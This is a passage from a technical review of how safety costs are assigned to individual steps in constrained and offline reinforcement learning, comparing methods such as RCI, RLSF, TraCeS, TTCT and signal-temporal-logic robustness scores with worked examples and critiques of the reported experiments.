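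Another option is to leave the costs undiscounted. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) does this when it redistributes a conversation's reward over its turns, so the redistributed rewards add up exactly to the original. But this may cause problems in offline training. RCI trains its policies with BCQ-Lagrangian, which keeps the agent close to the recorded actions and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. *SaFormer* (2023) found that algorithm extremely unstable with undiscounted costs, and the resulting policies exceeded the cost limit. RCI therefore needs an undiscounted cost for its theorem but may need a discounted one for training.

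Liu, Li and Zhang (2025), in *C2IQL*, keep the discount during learning but train an additional model to recover the undiscounted cost from the discounted values. They had found that inaccurate discounted approximations of the limit hurt the performance of their own algorithm. The new version earned more reward than its competitors on a standard set of offline tasks while staying within several different limits. Nobody seems to have combined it with moving cost to earlier steps.

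### The right total and the wrong step

Even without discounting, the theorem guarantees only the total cost. Suppose the model has learned to associate collisions with the irrelevant act at step 3, so its prediction jumps from 0 to 0.6 there and stays at 0.6 until the last step. In the crash, the six steps are assigned costs of 0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0 and 0.4, which add up to 1. In a safe drive that includes the same act, the costs are 0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0 and −0.6, which add up to 0. Both totals are correct, so the safety budget is unaffected, but the largest cost falls on a harmless act.

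Without discounting, an agent with unlimited experience would learn that the refund at step 6 cancels the charge at step 3. But to learn this, it has to carry information back from the end of the episode, which moving the cost was supposed to make unnecessary. Discounting makes the refund worth less than the charge, so the error remains however much data the agent collects. With γ = 0.9, the irrelevant act adds 0.12 to a safe driver's discounted cost.

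Spreading the cost evenly would also satisfy the theorem. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes IRCR, a method that divides an episode's return equally among its steps. On the icy bend, every step would be assigned one sixth of the cost, including the act that had nothing to do with the crash. The usefulness of return decomposition therefore depends on how accurate the predictions are partway through an episode.

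RCI's published training objective compares only the prediction at the end of an episode with the label, so it doesn't test the earlier predictions. A model could meet that objective by predicting 0 until the last step and then 1, which would leave the whole cost on the crash. RUDDER requires a prediction of the final return at every step, and a reimplementation in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) enforces this by penalizing errors after every prefix as well as at the end. The RCI software may do the same, since it builds on RUDDER, but the published formula doesn't include those extra penalties.

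The predictions also depend on the policy that collected the data. In the example, the model assigns high speed a cost of 0.4 because the recorded car usually brakes late. An agent that has learned to brake early no longer runs that risk, but a fixed model still adds the 0.4 and subtracts it later. RUDDER updates its model as the policy improves, whereas RCI computes all its reassigned costs before training the policy.

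Another difficulty is that a moved charge depends on the whole prefix, so the same action in the same state can carry different charges. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that an ideal redistribution generally has to depend on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. RCI's sequence model can do that, but its training rule uses a critic that receives only the current state and action.

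Moving the cost therefore only partly helps the agent that may read a confidential file before sending an email outside. Suppose it independently reads the file in half of its episodes and sends the email in half. Reading the file raises the predicted chance of a leak from 0.25 to 0.5, so the agent now receives a cost as soon as it reads. Sending the email then adds a cost of 0.5 if the agent has read the file and none if it hasn't, but a critic that can't distinguish the two cases still assigns the average, 0.25, to every email.

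### Tests on driving and a robot arm

Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on two simulated tasks. In one, a car drives along a busy highway, and a step is unsafe if the car comes within 0.2 units of another vehicle. In the other, a robot arm reaches for a target and must keep its tip out of a spherical danger zone. Both rules judge each moment on its own, so the tests show whether a method can recognize approaching danger, but not how it handles rules about running totals or forbidden sequences.

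They recorded 5,000 episodes for each task, mostly from agents that had learned to earn reward without regard to safety. An automatic evaluator ended each episode at its first unsafe step. They then trained policies with BCQ-Lagrangian under four ways of assigning the cost:

| Method | Charges used in training |
|---|---|
| Reward-Only | None, with an unlimited budget |
| Sparse | 1 at the step where the evaluator stopped the episode |
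| Hazard | The sum of two classifier outputs: whether a step comes from an unsafe episode, and whether it is the stopping point |
| RCI | The change in the predicted total cost, with the final correction |

Every method uses the same training algorithm, so the comparison isolates the effect of the charges fairly well. RCI had lower violation rates than Sparse and Hazard on both tasks, and Gelo and colleagues report a roughly fivefold reduction.

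Maps of the cost critics' predictions on the highway suggest why. The critic trained on Sparse predicted almost no cost until the car reached the point of violation, even when other vehicles were dangerously close. The critic trained on Hazard predicted danger only in a small area around that point. RCI's critic predicted a cost that rose gradually as the car approached traffic. One would expect this pattern if assigning cost to earlier steps makes it easier for the critic to learn. But the maps show risk by position, so they can't establish that the method identified the right actions.

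The budget also affected what the agents did. With a generous budget, the arm went straight for its target. With a strict one, it avoided the danger zone so strongly that it sometimes failed at the task. In the highway task, the car with the strictest budget left the road.

These budgets, set at the 10th to 50th percentiles of total cost in the recorded episodes, are hard to reconcile with the theory. If every total is 0 or 1, as the definitions require, those percentiles are also 0 or 1, and every episode meets a budget of 1. Yet the arm behaved differently under three budgets. The percentiles may have come from discounted totals, which the theorem doesn't cover.

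In the first of two further highway tests, RCI kept its advantage whether the recordings came from trained agents, random driving or an equal mixture of the two. In the second, it held up better than Sparse and Hazard when the labels were wrong. One version of this second test moved the stopping point by up to 15 steps in either direction. RCI's design should make it less sensitive to this error, because its model learns from the episode's total cost, which is 1 wherever the stop falls.

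The other version reversed the labels of a random 20% of episodes. When the true risk is p, a model that fits these labels well predicts 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. The predicted effect of high speed on the icy bend would shrink from 0.4 to 0.24, but it would still be noticeably larger than that of the irrelevant act. The final correction does not protect against reversed labels, because it makes the charges add up to the false label.

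### How strong is the evidence?

The reported violation rates are for selected policies. For each method, Gelo and colleagues tried five budgets, trained three policies at each, and evaluated the one with the fewest violations over 1,000 new simulated episodes. Choosing the best of 15 makes any method look safer than it is. If all 15 had a true violation rate of 5% and the choice relied on 1,000 episodes each, the winner would appear to have a rate of about 3.8%. This effect is far too small to explain a fivefold difference, and the other methods had the same advantage. The larger concern is that training runs can differ a great deal, so the best run may be a poor guide to a typical one. Someone with only recorded data also can't pick the safest policy this way without first running all the candidates.

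The claim that safety did not significantly reduce reward is weaker. On the highway, a t-test comparing RCI with the unconstrained agent gave t = 0.9962 and p = 0.3483. The main results average only five training runs per method, so a difference must reach about 2.3 standard errors to count as significant. Such a test would reliably detect only a gap of around two standard deviations, measured across runs, and could easily miss a substantial loss of reward. The experiments on data sources and label noise used only three runs per method.

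The evaluation of RCI also lacks a simple baseline that imitates only the safe episodes. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared methods on 38 datasets, and this baseline kept its costs below the limit on every task, while BCQ-Lagrangian often exceeded it. The baseline needs only the labels that RCI already has and doesn't require deciding which step to blame. It might do badly where safe episodes are rare or earn little reward, but without the comparison it is unclear how much of RCI's safety depends on moving the cost.

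Gelo and colleagues concede that RCI finds statistical associations between prefixes and violations, so it identifies risky situations rather than the actions that cause harm. Suppose the recorded drivers switch on their wipers when it snows, and the state doesn't include the weather. Wiper use then predicts collisions, and even a perfectly accurate model will assign a cost to switching them on. More data of the same kind would only make the model more confident in that assignment, even though driving through snow without wipers is more dangerous.

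## Can blame be learned from a verdict on the whole trajectory?

RCI relies on an evaluator who stops each episode at its first unsafe step. Often, though, an evaluator can only judge the episode as a whole. A passenger, for example, may be sure that a drive was unsafe without knowing which moment made it so. One verdict on a drive of 500 steps gives little information about any single step, so a learner has to compare many drives and look for actions that occur mostly in the unsafe ones.

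### Giving every step its trajectory's label

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) builds a method called RLSF on this comparison. An evaluator watches a trajectory in segments, which can be as long as the whole episode, and marks a segment unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. RLSF assumes that whether a step is unsafe depends only on the state and action at that step, and that the designer knows the budget.

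The obvious way to learn from such labels is unstable when segments are long. It estimates the probability p(s, a) that each step is safe, multiplies these estimates to get the probability that the whole segment is safe, and adjusts them to make the evaluator's labels as likely as possible. An untrained network that gives every step a probability of 0.5 gives a 500-step segment a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. If the label is "unsafe", this prediction already matches it, so the network learns almost nothing. If safe segments later push every estimate close to 1, a single unsafe segment can produce an enormous correction. Chirra and colleagues measured the gradients that drive training and found that they quickly vanished or exploded.

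Their solution was to replace one term. The chance that at least one step was unsafe is 1 minus the product of the p's. RLSF instead uses the product of the (1 − p)'s, which is the chance that every step was unsafe. In effect, it copies the segment's label onto each step and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. The best solution is then simple:

p(s, a) = d_g / (d_g + d_b)

Here d_g measures how often the step occurs in safe segments, and d_b measures how often it occurs in unsafe ones. RLSF assigns the step a penalty of 1 if this fraction is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

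Suppose late braking on the icy bend occurs in one safe segment and six unsafe ones. Its fraction is 1/7, or about 0.14, so RLSF penalizes it. The irrelevant act from step 3 occurs in three safe segments and five unsafe ones, which gives a fraction of 3/8, or 0.375, so RLSF penalizes it equally. If an act has no connection with safety, its fraction is the share of all segments that are safe. So when most of the data is unsafe, as it may well be early in training, RLSF penalizes all kinds of harmless acts.

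### Why the errors lean towards caution

These errors only ever make safe steps look unsafe. A truly unsafe step makes its whole segment unsafe, so it never occurs in a safe segment. Its d_g is 0, and RLSF always assigns it a cost. A policy's learned cost is therefore at least as high as its true cost, and a policy that stays within the budget under the learned cost also stays within it under the true cost. The proof assumes correct labels and feedback on every state-action pair. Even then, RLSF is certain to avoid assigning a cost to safe steps only if each segment is a single step long.

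Strictly speaking, blaming late braking is also a mistake, because late braking occurs in a safe segment. The blame is still useful because late braking raises the risk of a crash, but RLSF can't distinguish it from the useless blame placed on the irrelevant act.

The guarantee fails altogether when a violation depends on a combination of steps. Suppose again that an agent reads a confidential file in half of its episodes and, independently, sends an outside email in half. Data leaks in a quarter of the episodes. Exactly half of the episodes with an email are unsafe, so RLSF assigns no cost to sending one. The same is true of reading the file. The agent can therefore leak data in every episode at a learned cost of zero, unless the state records whether it has read the file.

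### How much does the caution cost?

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated control tasks, using a program that knew the true cost in place of the evaluator. On seven of them, its reward was within about 80% of the best run of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier and here had access to the true cost. But RLSF learned from whole-episode labels on only seven tasks. The other four involved small obstacles that the agent touched only briefly, and there the program labelled every step. On one of these tasks it labelled about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or nearly eight million steps. It also labelled every step in three driving scenarios, because an untrained driver was so dangerous that every long segment would have been marked unsafe. Labelling every step therefore avoided the problem of assigning blame on the tasks where it was hardest.

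RLSF was too cautious on a task where a simulated car had to circle inside a boundary. It earned a reward of 9.4, compared with 14.3 for the best run with the true cost. Raising the budget to offset the excess cost improved performance, but nobody knows the size of the excess in advance, and raising the budget by more than the excess removes the guarantee.

Chirra and colleagues suggest that excess caution can also perpetuate itself. If the learned cost is too high somewhere, the agent stays away and never collects the feedback that would correct it. A cost that is too low does get corrected, because the agent goes there and receives that feedback.

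An independent test found a much larger loss. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) compared four methods on six tasks, and RLSF had both the lowest reward and the lowest cost on every one. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, RLSF earned 5.8 at a cost of 8.2, while PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost earned 23.5 at a cost of 20.7. Li and colleagues think this is probably because RLSF overestimates costs when it learns from segments. This fits what Chirra and colleagues found when they varied segment length on a similar task.

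Other ways of learning from whole trajectories can err on the unsafe side. A common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which learns from people's judgements about which of two runs is better. These comparisons mainly show how runs rank by cost, but staying within a cost limit depends on the size of the costs. Li and colleagues point out that true costs are often skewed, because one collision can lead to several more, and that the standard model tends to miss these rare, very costly runs. In their tests, agents trained with it exceeded the cost limit on five of the six tasks. They corrected this by training the model to place unsafe runs well above the threshold instead of just over it, though too large a gap made the agent overcautious.

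### Estimating whether the rule has already broken

TraCeS doesn't need to know the budget, and it doesn't treat each step as safe or unsafe in itself. Low and colleagues train a recurrent network to read a trajectory step by step and estimate qₜ, the probability that the rule is still unbroken after step t. The estimate for the whole trajectory is a product of ratios:

q_T = q₁ × (q₂ / q₁) × (q₃ / q₂) × … × (q_T / q_(T−1))

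Everything except q_T cancels. The network outputs each ratio directly, and the charge for a step is the negative logarithm of its ratio:

cₜ = −log(qₜ / qₜ₋₁), with q₀ = 1

A step that leaves the estimate unchanged costs nothing, and one that halves it costs 0.69. The charges add up to −log q_T.

The table applies this to the icy bend, with invented estimates.

| Step | What the car does | Estimate that the rule is unbroken | Ratio to the previous estimate | Charge |
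|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approaches the bend | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Picks high speed | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Does something irrelevant | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Brakes late | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 5 | Holds its lane | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 6 | Hits a barrier | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.40 |
| Total | | | | 3.91 |

TraCeS assigns 87% of the blame to the crash, 10% to holding the lane, about 2% to late braking and about 0.5% to high speed. Yet high speed and late braking each raised the chance of a collision by 0.4, while holding the lane didn't change it. The blame falls this way because TraCeS estimates whether the rule has already been broken, whereas return decomposition predicts whether the episode will end badly. A perfect estimate would stay at 1 through step 5 and drop to 0 at step 6, which would put all the blame on the crash, as terminal attribution does. TraCeS can therefore find when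 a violation happened, even for a rule that nobody has written down, but a cost critic still has to trace the blame back to earlier steps.

Whether blame can be learned this way depends partly on when the labels are given. In their main tests, Low and colleagues label a trajectory at regular checkpoints, according to whether the rule has been broken by then. These labels teach the network that a fast car that hasn't crashed has not yet broken the rule. With a single label at the end, only the total blame across all steps has to match the verdict, so the network could just as well assign the blame to the high speed or to an irrelevant action.

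TraCeS also assumes that nothing can undo a violation. The network can't output a ratio above 1, so the estimate never rises and no step gets credit for undoing earlier harm. This suits the violations for which Low and colleagues designed it, such as crashing, entering a forbidden area or using up a safety budget, but not a rule that an account must be in credit at the end of the month, because a later deposit can make up for an overdraft.

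### From charges to a budget

A designer who uses TraCeS chooses d, the share of trajectories that should be acceptable. If the estimates are accurate, the requirement is that the average of q_T is at least d. But q_T is a product, and constrained reinforcement learning needs costs that add up. Low and colleagues get around this with Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

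log E[q_T] ≥ E[log q_T] = −E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T]

Therefore, if the expected total charge is at most −log d, the average of q_T is at least d. With d = 0.9, the budget is 0.105, and any standard CMDP algorithm can enforce it.

The drawback is extra caution. Suppose safe drives have a total charge of 0 and crashes have the 3.91 in the table. A budget of 0.105 then allows crashes in only 2.7% of drives, although the designer would accept about 10%. The limit tightens as the network classifies crashes more confidently. If it gives them an estimate of 0.001, the budget allows crashes in only 1.5% of drives. Discounting loosens the limit because it shrinks late charges, and the inequality doesn't cover discounted totals.

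Low and Kumar used the same inequality in 2024, in a method that also learned a safety model from labelled trajectories. Their target was for 90% of trajectories to comply with rules over a moving window. When they adjusted the Lagrange multiplier with the original constraint instead of the bound, the agent missed this target on all seven simulated robot and vehicle tasks. They concluded that the multiplier had been too low.

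### Giving the agent a memory

The blame TraCeS assigns to an action depends on what has happened so far, so the agent needs that information too. TraCeS therefore gives the network's summary of the past to both the policy and the cost critic, which RCI does not do.

When Low and Kumar removed their agent's summary but kept the same history-based penalties, the agent couldn't fully comply with the rules. It did worse than the full version on a walking, a hopping and a driving task.

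### Tests on twelve tasks

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks in which an agent had to circle inside a boundary, run under a speed limit or run along a corridor. Each step outside the permitted range added 1 to the trajectory's cost, and a trajectory became unacceptable once its total cost exceeded 25. TraCeS received only the labels, not the costs or the limit. The table gives averages over eight training runs. The "known cost" column is for PPO-Lagrangian. RLSF's software doesn't support the last four tasks.

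| Task | Known cost: reward / cost | RLSF: reward / cost | RLSF: labelled trajectories | TraCeS: reward / cost | TraCeS: labelled trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 3,244 | 43.2 / 16.2 | 5,830 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.7 / 29.1 | 39.9 / 2.6 | 3,422 | 41.1 / 19.8 | 5,465 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 7,479 | 17.4 / 11.3 | 4,005 |
| CarCircle2 | 16.2 / 28.3 | 13.7 / 20.2 | 7,601 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 4,341 |
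| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 9,036 | 2,885 / 19.5 | 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 4,349 | 2,373 / 22.4 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 6,690 | 1,611 / 17.1 | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 15,227 | 2,211 / 24.1 | 5,735 |
| AntRun | 684 / 25.4 | – | – | 591 / 21.4 | 6,521 |
| BallRun | 580 / 17.8 | – | – | 457 / 24.7 | 2,627 |
| CarRun | 578 / 22.0 | – | – | 568 / 23.3 | 8,832 |
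| DroneRun | 459 / 33.2 | – | – | 440 / 13.6 | 3,494 |

TraCeS kept its average cost below the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on five, even though it was given the true cost. A simpler method, which learned a cost for each step and the limit at the same time, stayed within the limit on only five tasks, possibly because adding the same amount to the learned limit and to every trajectory's total cost leaves all its predictions unchanged, so the labels can't determine either number.

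Training without access to the cost reduced the reward. TraCeS got less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on every task except Hopper, and the shortfall reached 21% on HalfCheetah and BallRun. The BallRun figure is uncertain because PPO-Lagrangian's reward there varied greatly between training runs.

RLSF was as cautious as its theory predicts, incurring less than a quarter of the permitted cost on five of its eight tasks. TraCeS earned more reward on six of the eight, but it also used more labelled trajectories on the two PointCircle tasks. When Low and colleagues limited TraCeS to 3,000 on those tasks, slightly fewer than RLSF had used, its advantage in reward disappeared.

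RLSF earned more reward than TraCeS on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with almost no cost. On Walker2d, TraCeS used nearly the whole cost budget and still earned 21% less. A policy that is free to incur more cost should be able to earn at least as much reward, so the blame TraCeS learned to assign probably steered the agent badly. Even with 10,000 labelled trajectories, TraCeS earned 2,329, still well below RLSF. Both tasks impose a speed limit, which suits RLSF's assumption that each step is safe or unsafe in itself.

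Average cost is also only an indirect measure of what TraCeS tries to control, which is the share of acceptable trajectories.

### Where do the charges fall?

Low and colleagues used two ratios to check whether TraCeS charged the right steps. One is the average charge on steps with no true cost, divided by the average charge over the whole trajectory. It was well below 1, so TraCeS mostly avoided charging those steps. This is good evidence that it does not simply spread the charges evenly over the trajectory.

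The other ratio compares the average charge in a five-step window with the trajectory's average. It rose above 1 around when the total cost passed 25. This mainly shows that the method can identify when the violation happened, though Low and colleagues take it as a sign of accurate credit assignment. As in the battery example, the step that crosses the limit does no more harm than the others that added to the total, so a method that explained the violation would charge them all equally.

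### Fewer labels and wrong labels

The label counts in the table understate the amount of feedback. Each labelled trajectory had a checkpoint every 20 steps on the running and circling tasks and every five steps on the corridor tasks. A Walker2d episode lasts 1,000 steps, so 5,735 trajectories supplied nearly 290,000 labels. Low and colleagues had also pretrained the network on other labelled data. This pretraining wasn't essential, since agents stayed within the limit on four tasks without it, though they earned less reward.

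With a much smaller set of 1,000 trajectories per task, TraCeS still kept its average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, but its reward on Walker2d fell to 1,657. Low and colleagues selected the trajectories on which the network's predictions were least certain. Selecting them at random produced costs above the limit on Hopper and BallRun.

Removing the checkpoints worsened the results more. In the strictest test, each of 5,000 trajectories received only one label, at the end. The average cost was 16.6 on Ant and 6.2 on CarRun, but 26.6 on AntRun and 50.8 on HalfCheetah. A single label for the whole trajectory was therefore enough on two of the four tasks.

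Incorrect labels also pushed costs over the limit on some tasks. Low and colleagues reversed a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels on four tasks and concluded that TraCeS is robust to moderate noise. Three of the tasks support this, since their costs stayed within the limit with up to 10% of labels wrong, but on Hopper the average cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9 with only 5% wrong. At 20%, three of the four tasks exceeded the limit, and the reward on AntRun fell by more than a third.

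In one small study, a person watched a simulated two-legged runner and labelled each trajectory by whether the runner fell within 150 steps. The agent received no other reward. After training on 100 labelled trajectories, TraCeS stayed upright in 67% of its evaluation runs, RLSF in 50% and the simpler method in 33%. Each figure comes from 30 runs, ten from each of three trained policies, so TraCeS succeeded 20 times and RLSF 15 times. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. It is also easy to see that a runner has fallen and when, so the study provides little evidence about how people would label subtler violations.

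### Learning charges from rules in ordinary language

A verdict is more informative if it comes with a reason. *From Text to Trajectory*, by Dong, Zhu and colleagues, describes the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT), which learns from trajectories, each paired with a sentence stating the rule it broke. The rules can limit how often something happens, forbid one event after another has occurred, require a minimum distance or involve simple arithmetic. One arithmetic rule gives the agent 20 health points and deducts three for stepping on lava and two for stepping on grass.

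TTCT turns the trajectory and the sentence stating the rule into lists of numbers, and training makes the two lists similar when the trajectory breaks the rule. The similarity should be high only at the step where the violation occurs. If the similarity passes a threshold at a step, TTCT gives that step a penalty of 1. On test data, this detected 98% of violations, but about one in five of its alarms was false.

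A separate part of TTCT places smaller charges on the steps before the violation. It predicts a total from the text of the rule and trains the charges for the earlier steps to add up to that total:

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_(T−1) = C(rule)

The total is itself a prediction, so training makes two of the model's outputs agree without checking either against a measured cost. The costs assigned to individual steps are always positive and are added to the cost of 1 for the violation. Unlike return decomposition, TTCT therefore changes the total cost, and an agent that nearly breaks a rule and then recovers still keeps the costs it has accumulated.

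Even so, the early charges seem to help. Dong and colleagues trained agents to collect objects in a grid and to steer a robot to a goal, under more than 200 rules. Every episode ended at the first violation. They compared TTCT's charges with the true cost, which was 1 at the violation and 0 elsewhere. They used three training algorithms on both tasks, and in every case TTCT led to fewer violations, by up to a factor of four, with similar rewards. When they kept the detector but removed the charges on earlier steps, most of the results fell back to roughly those of the true cost. The benefit therefore came from charging steps before the violation, which is good evidence that terminal attribution slows learning on these tasks.

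This result is weaker evidence that the charges fall on the right steps, because any reasonable warning before a violation might have helped the agent. In the few selected examples that Dong and colleagues show, the charge is higher for stepping on lava than on grass when lava takes more health points. When a rule limits the number of steps on lava, the charge is highest just before the agent uses up its allowed steps.

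TTCT still needs someone to define the rules precisely. Dong and colleagues used a program with prewritten sentence templates to describe the training trajectories, so the system learned from rules that a computer could already check. It may save work later, when the trained system is reused. When they applied it without further training to a new grid with a wall of lava, agents that learned from its predicted costs broke the rules about as rarely as agents that had the true cost.

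## Does measuring how badly a rule was broken show which steps to blame?

TTCT learns what a violation looks like, which is unnecessary when a program can already check the rule. The program can also measure how far the agent stayed from breaking the rule, or how badly it broke it. Narrowly avoiding a violation then scores differently from avoiding it easily, so each episode gives the agent more information than a yes-or-no verdict would. But the score applies to the whole trajectory, and it is usually calculated from a single moment.

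### Rules in signal temporal logic

*Signal temporal logic*, or STL, is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced it in 2004. Its basic conditions concern one moment, such as "the clearance is above zero". Rules combine these conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and with three operators that refer to a stretch of time:

- *always* φ requires φ to hold at every moment in the interval
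- *eventually* φ requires φ to hold at some moment in the interval
- φ *until* ψ requires ψ to become true at some moment in the interval, and φ to hold up to then

These operators cover all the kinds of rule in this report. A deadline is an "eventually" rule, and a required order of events is an "until" rule. A limit on a running total is an "always" rule, if the total is one of the measured quantities.

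The operators can also be nested. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that must visit regions A and B every three minutes during a ten-minute mission. In STL, this becomes an "always" operator covering minutes 0 to 7, which contains two "eventually" operators, one requiring a visit to A within the next three minutes and the other requiring a visit to B within the same time.

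### The robustness degree

The *robustness degree* ρ turns a rule into a signed number. Each basic condition has a margin, which is positive when the condition holds. For "speed below 40", the margin is 40 minus the speed. The score of a larger rule comes from the scores of its parts:

ρ(not φ) = −ρ(φ)

ρ(φ and ψ) = min(ρ(φ), ρ(ψ))

ρ(φ or ψ) = max(ρ(φ), ρ(ψ))

ρ(always φ) = the smallest ρ(φ) at any moment in the interval

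ρ(eventually φ) = the largest ρ(φ) at any moment in the interval

The score of "φ until ψ" depends on each moment t at which ψ might become true. Each t is assigned the smaller of ψ's score at t and φ's lowest score before t. The score of the whole formula is the largest of these values.

A positive score means the trajectory follows the rule, and a negative score means the trajectory breaks it. This property is called *soundness*. The verdict would stay the same if every margin changed by less than the size of the score, for example by less than 3 when the score is 3.

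On the icy bend, the rule "always keep some clearance" scores

min(8, 7, 6, 3, 1, −1) = −1,

and the number comes from step 6 alone.

For a missed deadline, the score comes instead from the step that was closest to success. Suppose a robot must reach its charger within four steps, and is 5, 3, 2 and 4 metres away at those steps. The score is max(−5, −3, −2, −4) = −2, which comes from step 3 and doesn't show at which step the robot wasted time.

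The score for an "until" rule can come from a step in the middle of a run. Suppose a car must stay below 40 km/h until it has left a bend. Its speed margins over four steps are 10, 5, −2 and 3, and it leaves the bend at step 4, by 5 metres. The score is min(5, 10, 5, −2) = −2, which comes from the speeding at step 3.

When a rule combines several quantities, the choice of units can decide which quantity sets the score. In *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019) describe a robot whose position must exceed 5, on a scale of 0 to 10, and whose battery must exceed 30%. At position 6, the robot scores 1 whether its battery is at 31% or 100%. They therefore rescale every quantity to the same range before comparing margins.

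### The shadowing problem

If the car on the icy bend had kept 5 metres of clearance instead of 3 at step 4, with the other margins unchanged, the score would still be −1, because the score is the worst margin. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the *shadowing problem*. A learning algorithm tries variations on its behaviour and keeps the ones that score better, so it can't select for an improvement that leaves the score unchanged.

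Shadowing hides an improvement only if the improvement doesn't carry through to the worst moment. Real braking at step 4 would usually also leave more room at steps 5 and 6, and the score would rise. In the battery example, the score is 25 − 27 = −2, and it comes from the ninth step. Saving one unit at any of the nine steps lowers the total at the ninth step by 1, so it raises the score by 1. The score therefore responds equally to all nine actions, as it should for a running total.

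Shadowing is a bigger problem when a rule has separate parts. If an agent must visit both A and B and is far from both, moving closer to the nearer one doesn't change the score, which improves only when the agent approaches the farther one.

### Splitting the score into step rewards

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, and a minimum is not a sum. Aksaray and colleagues got around this with a smooth approximation called *log-sum-exp*. For margins ρ₁ to ρₙ,

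min(ρ₁, …, ρₙ) ≈ −(1/β) log(e^(−βρ₁) + … + e^(−βρₙ)),

where β is a positive number that the designer picks. The approximation is never above the true minimum and never more than (log n)/β below it. For a single trajectory, raising the approximate score is the same as lowering the sum inside the logarithm. Each step can therefore carry its own charge, e^(−βρₜ), which grows quickly as the margin shrinks.

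The table shows how these charges divide the blame for the crash.

| Step | What the car does | Margin (metres) | Share of the charge, β = 1 | Share of the charge, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approaches the bend | 8 | 0.0% | 6% |
| 2 | Picks high speed | 7 | 0.0% | 7% |
| 3 | Does something irrelevant | 6 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 4 | Brakes late | 3 | 1.6% | 16% |
| 5 | Holds its lane | 1 | 11.7% | 25% |
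| 6 | Hits a barrier | −1 | 86.6% | 37% |

Raising the margin at step 4 now lowers the total charge. But the charges depend on the distance to the barrier, not on what caused the crash. At both settings, the irrelevant act gets a larger charge than the decision to drive fast, and holding the lane gets a larger charge than braking late. The charges are better understood as an early warning. With β = 1, the car is charged 0.37 at step 5, so a cost critic has to trace the blame back through one fewer step.

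A smaller β spreads the warning to earlier steps, but it can change which drives count as dangerous. With β = 0.2, the crash gets a total penalty of 3.3, while a car that stays exactly 1 metre from the barrier at all six steps gets 4.9, even though it never breaks the rule. For "eventually" rules, the error can instead make a failure look like a success, because log-sum-exp overestimates a maximum. With β = 0.2, the robot that never reached its charger would score about +3.6, as if it had met the rule by a wide margin.

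With a large β, the approximation is accurate but the charges fall almost entirely on the worst step. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses β = 50, so a step whose margin is 0.1 worse than another's receives about 150 times the charge.

Wang and colleagues trained a simulated warehouse robot on two tasks: reaching a storage area and staying there briefly, and visiting two loading stations every three steps. For each task, they compared a reward based only on whether the rule held with one based on the margin by which it held or was broken. Both versions also had to tolerate small delays. Over 1,000 test runs, the robot completed the storage task in 96.7% of runs with the yes-or-no reward and 95.7% with the margin reward, and the patrol task in 64.8% and 65.7%. Both differences are small enough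 to be due to chance. The margin reward did steer the robot towards the centre of the storage area, and it seemed to speed up learning on the patrol. Wang and colleagues think the results were so similar largely because the two rewards are nearly the same with such a large β.

Such rules require memory, so Aksaray and colleagues let the agent see its last few positions, enough to judge the inner part of the rule. This quickly enlarges the agent's table of action values, which had more than 4,500 entries for the patrol on a grid of only 16 squares. *TGPO* (2025) notes that most of these early methods work only with limited nesting, fixed time windows or grid-like worlds. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses an automaton, which can sometimes replace the list of past positions.

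### Averages in place of minima

Mehdipour and colleagues replace the minimum with averages. After scaling, all scores lie between −1 and 1. If every part of an "and" or "always" rule has a positive score ηᵢ, the combined score is a geometric mean:

η = [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂) … (1 + ηₙ)]^(1/n) − 1

If any part is zero or negative, the combined score is the arithmetic mean of the negative parts, with every positive part counted as zero:

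η = (1/n) × [min(η₁, 0) + … + min(ηₙ, 0)]

Varnai and Dimarogonas reprint the second formula with positive parts in place of negative ones. This must be a mistake, because a broken rule could then never score below zero.

Suppose the scaled margins on the icy bend are 0.4, 0.35, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 and −0.05. Only the last is negative, so the score is −0.05/6, or about −0.008. Raising the margin at step 4 from 0.15 to 0.25 has no effect, because positive margins count as zero once the rule is broken. If the car had finished with a margin of 0.05, the same change would have raised the score from 0.21 to 0.23. The averages therefore reflect partial progress in safe drives and in drives with several bad moments, but they can't show whether step 4 contributed to this crash.

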